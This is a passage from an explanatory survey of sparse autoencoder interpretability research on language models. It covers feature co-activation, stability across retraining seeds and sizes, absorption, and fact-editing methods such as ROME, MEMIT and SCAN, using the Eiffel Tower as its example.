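The comparison is uneven because covariance is computed from the activations and so must follow co-occurrence, whereas the strength of a pair term comes from the learned weights. A low correlation shows that the terms aren't just co-occurrence counts, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched the combined concept, and about 12% scored above 0.9. This figure would be easier to interpret with the same figure for randomly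 paired features.

They also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE directions worked better than those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of the concepts. The researchers added only the two individual directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, not the pair direction dᵢⱼ, so the result suggests that PolySAE learned better individual features but doesn't test the interaction.

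The extra terms also did not consistently improve reconstruction. For the standard TopK design on GPT-2 small, the error rose slightly from 0.52 to 0.55. If the language model often represented concepts through such interactions, one might expect an SAE that includes them to fit its activations better. PolySAE precisely defines the difference between composition and co-occurrence, but there is still little evidence that the language model itself multiplies features.

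### Features that share a token

Features can also activate together because a word's meaning is ambiguous to the model. In a December 2024 study, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined which features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B are active on the same token. If two features were independent, the share of tokens on which both are active would be the product of their separate shares, so two features each active on 1% of tokens would overlap on 0.01%. Many pairs overlapped less often than they would if they were independent, and some overlapped much more often.

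The researchers turned the overlaps into Jaccard scores and removed weak edges until no cluster had more than 200 features. Some clusters seemed to reflect composition. One in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". A central feature was active in every case, and the balance between a "some" feature and an "all" feature indicated the quantity. The "some" feature was more active on "many of", and the "all" feature was more active on "almost all of".

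A feature's role can depend on the other features in its cluster. In one GPT-2 small cluster, seven features each stood for a day of the week. An eighth looked like another "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, but alongside the others it indicated that the token had no preceding space.

Other clusters seemed to reflect ambiguity. One in GPT-2 small had separate features for "how" in questions and "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this is". Both were partly active when the meaning was unclear from the text. Similarly, features for the French capital and Paris Hilton might both be active on "Paris" until the next word appears. A high co-activation score would then reflect two possible meanings of the word, not a connection between the city and the person.

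A cluster can also leave out related features. One cluster covered the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", whose feature rarely activated alongside the others despite pointing in a similar direction. Clarke and colleagues suspect that feature absorption is the cause. They also found that clusters became smaller and rarer as SAEs grew, so a link found this way may disappear in a larger SAE even though the language model hasn't changed.

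### Checking the edges of a knowledge graph

In the knowledge graphs that Winnicki and colleagues built from a biology textbook, each edge is also labeled with a relation. For a co-occurrence edge, a language model checks whether sentences that activate both features express both concepts. It then proposes a short phrase for the relation, using sentences that activate only one of the features to rule out wrong interpretations. The system rejects phrases that are too general, state the relation in the wrong direction or merely repeat the feature labels.

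One edge joined a feature labelled "yellow" to one for national parks. The shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the connection came from the place name, not the colour. Someone who saw only the labels might have explained the edge differently.

For edges between layers 20 and 21, the researchers compute a score on each token:

E = (earlier feature active) × read × t × write × (later feature active)

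The first and last terms are 1 or 0. "Read" measures how well the earlier feature's direction matches what a transcoder unit responds to, *t* is the unit's activation, and "write" measures how strongly the unit's output supports the later feature. With invented values of 0.5, 4 and 0.3 for these three terms, the score is 0.6 if both features are active and zero otherwise. The weight of the edge is the sum of the scores over a sentence and over all transcoder units.

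Winnicki and colleagues checked the co-occurrence graph against the structure of the textbook. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight joined features associated with the same chapter. This shows that the edges follow topics, but part of the agreement may come from the filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. Following topics is also much easier than getting a relation right. The researchers don't claim that the edges between layers show the model's unique causal structure.

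### How the procedure might run on the Eiffel Tower

This example is hypothetical. To apply Deng and colleagues' method to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a researcher would put a few worked examples before it, such as Big Ben in London and the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. The sentence itself has about ten tokens, so it could contribute at most about 50 features per layer, or 1,300 across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. After drawing the edges and removing common features, the researcher might find one group active on the tower's name and another associated with naming cities.

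The link to Paris could easily fall between these groups. The tower's features are active on its name, whereas a feature that prepares the answer "Paris" may be active only on the final "of". If two features are each active on a single but different token, their correlation over *n* tokens is

r = −1 / (n − 1)

For ten tokens, that's about −0.11, far below 0.9. The method would draw no edge, even if attention carried the information directly from the tower to the answer. Ablating the tower group and measuring the effect on the Paris feature could still show the connection.

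A Paris feature might instead be active on "Tower" itself and so belong to the tower group. To find it, the researcher could build groups for several landmarks and look for features that the Eiffel Tower shares with the Louvre and Notre-Dame but not with the Colosseum or Big Ben.

The swaps would then test whether the groups do what their names suggest:

| Group ablated | Group raised | Expected answer |
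|---|---|---|
| None | None | Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | Rome |
| Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Paris |
| City | Country | France |
| Eiffel Tower and city | Colosseum and country | Italy |

The Louvre swap is a useful control because a correct swap would not change the answer, while general damage probably would. If all these swaps succeed, they would show that the model can get from a landmark to its city through these groups.

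## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

Even if the swaps work and a researcher can identify one feature for the Eiffel Tower and another for Paris, both features come from a single SAE. Training starts from random weights, and a second SAE with a different random start, or seed, may divide the same activations into different features. If the second SAE has no feature for the tower, the link was partly a product of the first SAE.

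### Matching two autoencoders

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 500 in an SAE with another seed. To compare them, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second. They can then match each feature with its nearest neighbour, which allows two features to have the same partner, or require a one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Here are some invented values:

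| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Eiffel Tower" | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Both features have B1 as their nearest neighbour, and both pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs "Paris" with B1 and "Eiffel Tower" with B2, because this gives a higher total similarity (0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20) than the reverse pairing (0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95). "Eiffel Tower" then fails the cut-off. If B1 is a shared feature for the city and the tower, the one-to-one result is more useful, because the second SAE no longer has two separate features to link.

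A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "matching" features can differ quite a lot. Such a match is still very unlikely to happen by chance, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. They matched features between the SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

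The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear label such as "Eiffel Tower" therefore doesn't show that a feature would return if the SAE were retrained.

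Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain any similarity between features in two of these SAEs.

### Which features come back

A comparison of two SAEs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always returns from one that happened to return once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and the same data. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated the probability that its feature *i* reappears:

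pᵢ = (other SAEs containing a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but individual features varied widely. About 52% were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The researchers matched features by nearest neighbour, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same result.

They then switched features off and measured the effect. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly affected the model's predictions, while removing stable ones did far more harm. This is probably because a feature that explains much of the activations also greatly reduces the training loss,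 so training tends to find it from any starting point. If a feature contributes little, many alternatives will do almost as well.

Most unstable features responded to superficial patterns, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Louapre discarded features for fragments such as "iff", and these look like typical unstable features.

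His Eiffel Tower feature is harder to classify. It concerns a real building, but it activates most strongly on one word fragment and is active on only 0.007% of tokens. The average unstable feature in GPT-2 is active much more often, although the two SAEs are too different for a direct comparison.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, but automatic labels could still score well. Stability is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects what the model has learned, while a high label score is not.

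### How a subspace can return without its features

The unstable features didn't point in entirely new directions each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE and used them to describe the unstable features of another. They worked almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions. An invented example in three dimensions shows how the space can return when the features don't:

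| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) |
| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) |

In each SAE, the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The highest cosine between a feature in the first SAE and one in the second is ⅔, or about 0.67, so no pair passes the cut-off. Every feature counts as lost, although both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space.

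To check that this can happen in training, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence is less clear in a real model, GPT-2, where the unstable features effectively filled about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even unrelated spaces of that size would overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

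If the features for Paris behaved like this, ablating a single one could have a different effect with each seed, while ablating the whole space they span might have nearly the same effect every time. A researcher could report both results. If the effect of ablating a single feature varied much more across seeds, that would suggest that the link is real but that the SAE divides it up arbitrarily.

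### Predicting stability from one run

Few researchers can afford to train 96 SAEs on a large model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much a single run can show. They used TopK SAEs, in which *k* is the number of features the SAE may keep on each token. For each of three values of *k*, they trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. They called a feature stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. The results after one billion training tokens were:

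| *k* | Stable features | Features active often enough to study |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

At *k* = 256, most features never activated, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. An SAE that can use 256 features to describe 512 numbers is barely sparse, so many different sets of directions could fit the activations about equally well. This may explain why stability fell so sharply.

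The researchers then trained a simple classifier on six statistics that can be computed from a single SAE, including how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. This task was a little easier than classifying every feature, because the researchers left out features that had returned in only one of the other two SAEs.

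The best single predictor of whether a feature would return was "neighbour crowding", the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest features in the same SAE. Crowded features were more likely to return. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an isolated direction should be easy to find again. Matched features also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not. This suggests that crowded features don't match just because a crowded region offers more chances to pass the cut-off by accident.

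This is encouraging for landmark features with close neighbours, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. However, the largest SAE that Lim and colleagues tested had 16,384 features, and the SAE that contains the bridge feature has about 2,000 times as many. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as on the one it was developed on. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the six statistics to fit that model.

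### Both ends of a link

A link between two features needs both of them to return. If each does so with probability 0.64, and independently of the other, then

P(both return) = 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41

The 0.64 comes from the *k* = 64 result, which required a match in two retrained SAEs, so the 41% is the chance that both ends of a link return in both retrainings. For a single retraining, the average of 0.75 in GPT-2 gives 56%. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B, under their stricter definition, gives 9%. At 0.64 each, all three features in a chain such as Dallas, Texas and Austin would return 26% of the time.

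Independence is a convenient assumption, but there are good reasons to doubt it. With two ends at 0.64, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 64%. It would be towards the top if linked features tend to be equally stable. Suppose 60% of features always return and the other 40% return a tenth of the time, which again averages 0.64. If both ends of a link always belong to the same group, both return with probability

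0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 0.1² ≈ 0.60

Two features in the same crowded neighbourhood might well be alike in this way.

Both features in a pair would return less often if they compete for the same match. In the matching example, "Paris" returned and "Eiffel Tower" didn't because the second SAE had one feature for both. An average return rate may also fit neither feature. Paris comes up far more often than most of its landmarks, so its feature might return 90% of the time and a landmark's 40%. If the two return independently, both would return 36% of the time.

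Both features may return without the link between them. Matching compares directions, and Lim and colleagues note that features active on the same tokens may still play different causal roles. Conversely, the second SAE might split the Paris feature into two that together have the same effect as the original. It would be better to measure the link directly, for example by training five SAEs, looking for the city and landmark features in each, repeating the ablation, and reporting how often it changes the answer as predicted.

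### Making features more stable

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make features more reproducible by penalising large weights in the SAE:

loss = reconstruction error + λ (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Here W_enc and W_dec contain the encoder and decoder weights. The researchers fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the decoder term was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder.

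On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of working features that returned across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it left about 90% of the features inactive. In one SAE, only 1,699 of 16,384 still worked. If 35% of those returned, there would be about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Much of the percentage increase therefore comes from having fewer working features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 features from the start would learn much the same ones, but they didn't test this. An SAE with so few features is unlikely to have one for the Eiffel Tower.

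They also report that the success rate for steering doubled with the penalty, from 6.3% to 13.0%. They sampled 300 features from each SAE but steered only with those that received a valid label, which were all 300 without the penalty and 185 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%, and the increase from 6.3% could easily be chance. So the penalty may help, but mainly for features that someone can already interpret.

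Their starting point of under 2% is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found in the same layer of the same model. The stricter definition explains only part of the gap, because fewer than 10% of the unpenalised features had a match even by decoder direction alone. Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs had twice as many features, and other training choices probably mattered too. For example, Lim and colleagues gave every SAE the data in the same order, which they think made matches easier to find. A stability figure from one set of SAEs therefore can't replace a test on another.

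The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, these were the shares of features that passed the 0.7 test for both encoder and decoder:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
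| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. With a different seed, the agreement would probably be even lower.

Yet the small-data SAEs did about as well on many practical tests. One ReLU SAE trained on only 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on the RAVEL test, compared with 0.641 for the reference. Both had well over a thousand features active on each token, so the test had many features to combine. Still, the result suggests that a link measured through a large set of features, chosen again for each SAE, can be reproducible even if most of the individual features aren't.

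### When the autoencoder grows

Retraining with more features can change the results even more than a new seed. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, and their largest had eleven. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation for why one feature splits into several. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" directions, using only a few at a time. An SAE with too few features has to mix these directions. Under further assumptions, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common.

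Their illustration uses pets, dogs and cats, but it works equally well for a city with two landmarks:

| Features available | What the SAE learns | Is any feature active on both landmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly Paris, with a little of each landmark | Yes |
| Two | "Paris + Eiffel Tower" and "Paris + Louvre" | No |
| Three | "Paris", "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" | Yes |

The general Paris feature disappears in the medium-sized SAE and comes back in the large one. If the three atomic directions are at right angles and equally strong, the two mixed features in the medium-sized SAE have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain Paris. In the large SAE, the cosine between "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" is zero, so the statistical link between them disappears even though the language model hasn't changed. Peng and colleagues think the Alcatraz and Presidio features are close to the Golden Gate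 Bridge feature for the same reason, because each may include part of a direction for the region.

They tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In one experiment, they looked for features that respond to words beginning with "a". The best feature was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24% in an SAE with 2,048 features and 95% in the largest. Features for different prefixes became less similar as the SAE grew. For prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the SAE with about 33,000 features to 0.008 in the one with about 131,000.

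About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one. For a 32,768-feature SAE, the figure was 49% in one embedding model and 39% in the other. Common features were more likely to persist, so a feature for "Paris" is more likely to persist than one for a little-known church in the city.

The researchers also looked for features that identify the country or continent of about 69,000 cities, and on average the two largest SAEs did best at both. However, they had to put each city into a question, such as which continent it is in, because no SAE could reliably detect the continent from the city's name alone. They didn't intervene on any features, and they left residual streams to future work, so the theory is still untested on the activations where researchers have looked for landmark features.

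Splitting may also depend partly on *k*. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, the dip for "a" words disappeared. But Gerasimov and colleagues, like Lim and colleagues, found that raising *k* made features less stable across seeds. Raising *k* to get a general Paris feature back may therefore mean that fewer features reappear when the seed changes.

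### How absorption disguises a link

In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, the specific feature takes over part of the general one. Suppose a token contains the Paris direction and the Eiffel Tower direction, each with a strength of 5 and at right angles. An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

5 × Paris + 5 × Eiffel Tower

7.1 × (Paris + Eiffel Tower)/√2

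The sparsity penalty from the first section is 10 for the first version and 7.1 for the second. Training therefore favours an "Eiffel Tower" feature that contains Paris and a "Paris" feature that is inactive whenever the text mentions the tower.

Common measures of a link then give conflicting results. The decoder directions of "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" now have a cosine of 0.71, which suggests a strong link. But the two features are never active together on these tokens, so a search by co-activation finds no link. Ablating "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" also has no effect, because the feature was already at zero. Someone relying only on the ablation might conclude that the model recalls the tower's location without using anything it knows about Paris.

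Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption, yet in their experiments it also increased the overlap in features between seeds. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available measure wasn't designed for SAEs on MLP outputs.

It would, however, interfere with a promising way to find links that run from a city to its landmarks. Peng and colleagues look for pairs in which a general feature is active on most texts that activate a specific one, but not the reverse:

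P(general | specific) = n(both) / n(specific)

The invented counts for "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" in the first section gave 80% in one direction and 27% in the other. With enough texts, such a pair would pass the method's main thresholds, making "Paris" the parent of "Eiffel Tower". The method also removes shortcuts, so "France" would not be a direct parent of "Eiffel Tower" if "Paris" came between them. In the study's largest SAE for one embedding model, the method found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including one from jazz to John Coltrane. If absorption were complete, no text would activate both features, and the method would miss the pair.

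### Breaking features down and building a hierarchy

A landmark feature may not be a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that no SAE yields a definitive set of features. One of their tools is a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few new ones. Paulo and Belrose cite the success of this decomposition as evidence that features are divisible.

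A meta-SAE might rewrite the Eiffel Tower direction as a sum of directions for Paris, towers and tourism. This would reveal a connection to Paris without running any text through the model, but the connection would only be statistical. The Paris part might be there because of absorption, and the model might never use it to answer a question. The method is also in tension with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues treat the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and smaller SAEs' features as mixtures of them. If a meta-SAE can break down the largest SAE's features too, those features aren't the final atoms.

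Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relation between general and specific features into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE of 16 or 64 more specific features, which can be active only when the general one is. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼ dⱼ + cⱼ)

where the sum covers the active general features, zⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, dⱼ is its direction, and cⱼ is the contribution of at most one of its specific features. In one example, a general "marriage" feature has specific features for divorce and engagement. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the design gave better reconstructions than an ordinary TopK SAE.

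Ideally, "Paris" would be a general feature with the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre beneath it. The SAE's structure would then contain the link, and "Paris" would always be active when the Eiffel Tower feature was. But the design comes from research on categories, such as corgis as a kind of dog, and the Eiffel Tower is not a kind of Paris. Training might instead put it under "towers" or "tourist attractions", and its parent might change from one seed to another. Muchane and colleagues set out to test reconstruction, interpretability and whether the SAE learns a real hierarchy, but these tests don't show whether a landmark would keep the same parent after retraining.

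### What stays the same in the language model

Retraining an SAE doesn't change the language model's weights. If the model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris before, it will still do so afterwards, even if the new SAE has no feature for the Eiffel Tower. A missing feature is therefore no evidence that the model has lost the fact or stores it unreliably.

To tell the two kinds of instability apart, a researcher needs at least one test without an SAE, such as swapping the whole vector at "Tower" between the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower. The SAE's seed can't affect this result. They could then try to get the same change using only the city features of five separately trained SAEs:

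| Replacing the whole vector | Replacing only the city features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works with all five SAEs | The link doesn't depend on the seed |
| Works | Works with two of the five | The SAEs divide the information differently |
| Works | Fails with all five | The features miss the information, or the researcher chose the wrong ones |
| Fails | Fails with all five | The model probably keeps the city at another token or layer |

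The model's own knowledge can also be unstable. For instance, it may give the right city for one wording of the question and the wrong city for another. Retraining the SAE doesn't test for this, so the researcher would have to repeat the whole-vector test with several wordings.

Peng and colleagues matched features between the largest SAEs for their two embedding models, based on how similarly the features responded to the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. Some of the unmatched features may represent concepts that only one of the models has, but others might have gone unmatched even between two SAEs for the same model.

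## Rewriting facts through sparse features

Swapping or clamping a feature affects only the run in which it is done. Fact editing aims for a lasting change, for example making the model consistently place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a few recognisable features connect the tower to its city, changing only those should do less damage than changing the weights around them. A recent method called SCAN tries to do this, building on several years of work on editing facts without sparse features.

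### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In an example on the paper's project page, a small change to GPT-J's weights makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *But is it really in Rome?*, an independent look at ROME's limits, quotes output from an edited model that puts the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica, so the edit evidently did more than add one memorised sentence.

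To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLPs rather than attention.

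ROME therefore changes one MLP in the middle of the model. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's output matrix *W* as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key *k* is the MLP's internal activity on a name, and the value *Wk* is what the MLP adds to the residual stream, including facts about the thing named. The edit has three steps:

1. Average the MLP's activity on "Tower" over 50 short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". This gives the key k\*.
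2. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" but leaves its predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" almost unchanged.
3. Change *W* so that k\* now produces v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

*C* is computed from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that other keys often use. Any other key *k* receives a fraction of the change:

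fraction = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

As a made-up example, let *C* be the identity matrix, the tower's key (2, 0) and the Louvre's key (1, 2). The fraction for the Louvre is 2/4, so half of the push towards Rome also applies to the Louvre. An edit affects one landmark alone only if that landmark's key differs enough from its neighbours' keys.

### Three scores for an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by whether it works on the original prompt (reliability), whether it works on paraphrases (generalisation) and whether it leaves other facts alone (locality). For the Eiffel Tower, the tests might be:

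| Score | Prompt | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome |
| Generalisation | "To visit the Eiffel Tower, fly to" | Rome |
| Locality | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris |

The most common test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false facts. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the model's top answer. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on the edited prompts, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored only 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100.0% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the neighbours, because it gave the new answer for many of them too.

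CounterFact's locality prompts keep the relation and change the subject. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they would test whether the model also places the Louvre in Rome, but not whether it still correctly names who built the Eiffel Tower.

### What else should change

If the tower moves to Rome, other facts have to move with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give the example of moving Rome to France. The Colosseum would then be in France as well, though nobody edited the Colosseum. They wrote tests for six kinds of effect, which for the Eiffel Tower could look like this:

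| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country is the tower in? | Italy |
| Composition with a fact about the new answer | Which river runs through the tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | Which city is the tower's restaurant in? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Which city is the *Tour Eiffel* in? | Rome |
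| Preservation | Which landmark does Rome have besides the tower? | The Colosseum, for example |
| Relation specificity | Whose company built the tower? | Gustave Eiffel's |

Preservation applies when an edit adds an answer to a relation that already has several, so the preservation row uses an edit to Rome's list of landmarks instead.

Cohen and colleagues used only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each kind of composition. It scored 37.6% for relation specificity, so editing one fact about a subject typically ruined more than half of the other facts tested about it. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalisation score was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Aliases were the exception, with every method scoring at least 86.8% on every model.

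Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the weight edits. On LLaMA 7B it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The models tested are old, and the larger ones did better under ROME, so the exact scores wouldn't apply to a current model.

Researchers don't fully agree on what a consistent edit would be. In the rating instructions of *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), a passage that puts the tower in "Rome, Italy" loses marks for contradicting the old fact that the tower is in France. By Cohen and colleagues' logic, the edited model should place the tower in Italy.

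### Finding a fact and editing it

ROME's design suggests finding where a model stores a fact and then editing it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal-tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

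At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT change, yet the edits still worked.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it seems. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little other variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, scores, models and datasets. A strong enough edit can apparently override a fact from almost anywhere upstream. Making the model place the tower in Rome by changing some set of features is therefore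 poor evidence that those features stored its location as Paris.

### What an edit does to the features

*Circuit-Diff*, from September 2026, works in the opposite direction, using an edit to find features. The researchers used MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, to make Gemma 2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They made attribution graphs before and after the edit with the same transcoder, then looked for features that were active in only one graph.

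The features that disappeared were mostly on the last word of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. The top one promotes French words and is active on text about the Grand Palais in Paris, and another is active on "Louvre Museum in Paris". Some of the new features were on the last word too, including one that is active on text about places in Rome. Others were on the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT had changed the weights. One feature on that token promotes "Italy".

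The edit changed more than the name of the city. Features for Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes appeared, while features for the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared. If the model now links the tower to Italy and ancient Rome, it might also get some other facts that follow from the new location right, but the researchers didn't test it on the tower's country or river.

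The comparison needs a strict filter. Without one, across 500 other edits, 94.4% of the features in an average edited graph counted as having appeared. When the researchers kept only changes larger than those on prompts about neighbouring subjects, the share fell to 14.0%. Some features also appeared after many unrelated edits, one of them in 12 of 25, so they probably reflect how MEMIT edits the model rather than any fact. The transcoder, which was trained on the unedited model, described the edited one much less accurately.

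Clamping tests on 24 edits give the method some support. Turning on the top 5% of new features in the unedited model raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. The two selection methods worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer. These features can therefore push the model towards the new answer, but the edits were still made by changing the weights in the ordinary way.

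### How SCAN edits through features

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, make the change in the features. Their method, from March 2026, uses existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the tower to Rome would work like this:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and draw an attribution graph for the answer "Paris".
2. Prune the graph, keeping the features with the most total influence on the answer.
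3. Of these, select the features that are active on "Tower", the subject's last token.
4. Train new decoder vectors for the selected features until the model answers "Rome".
5. Store the list of features together with their new vectors.
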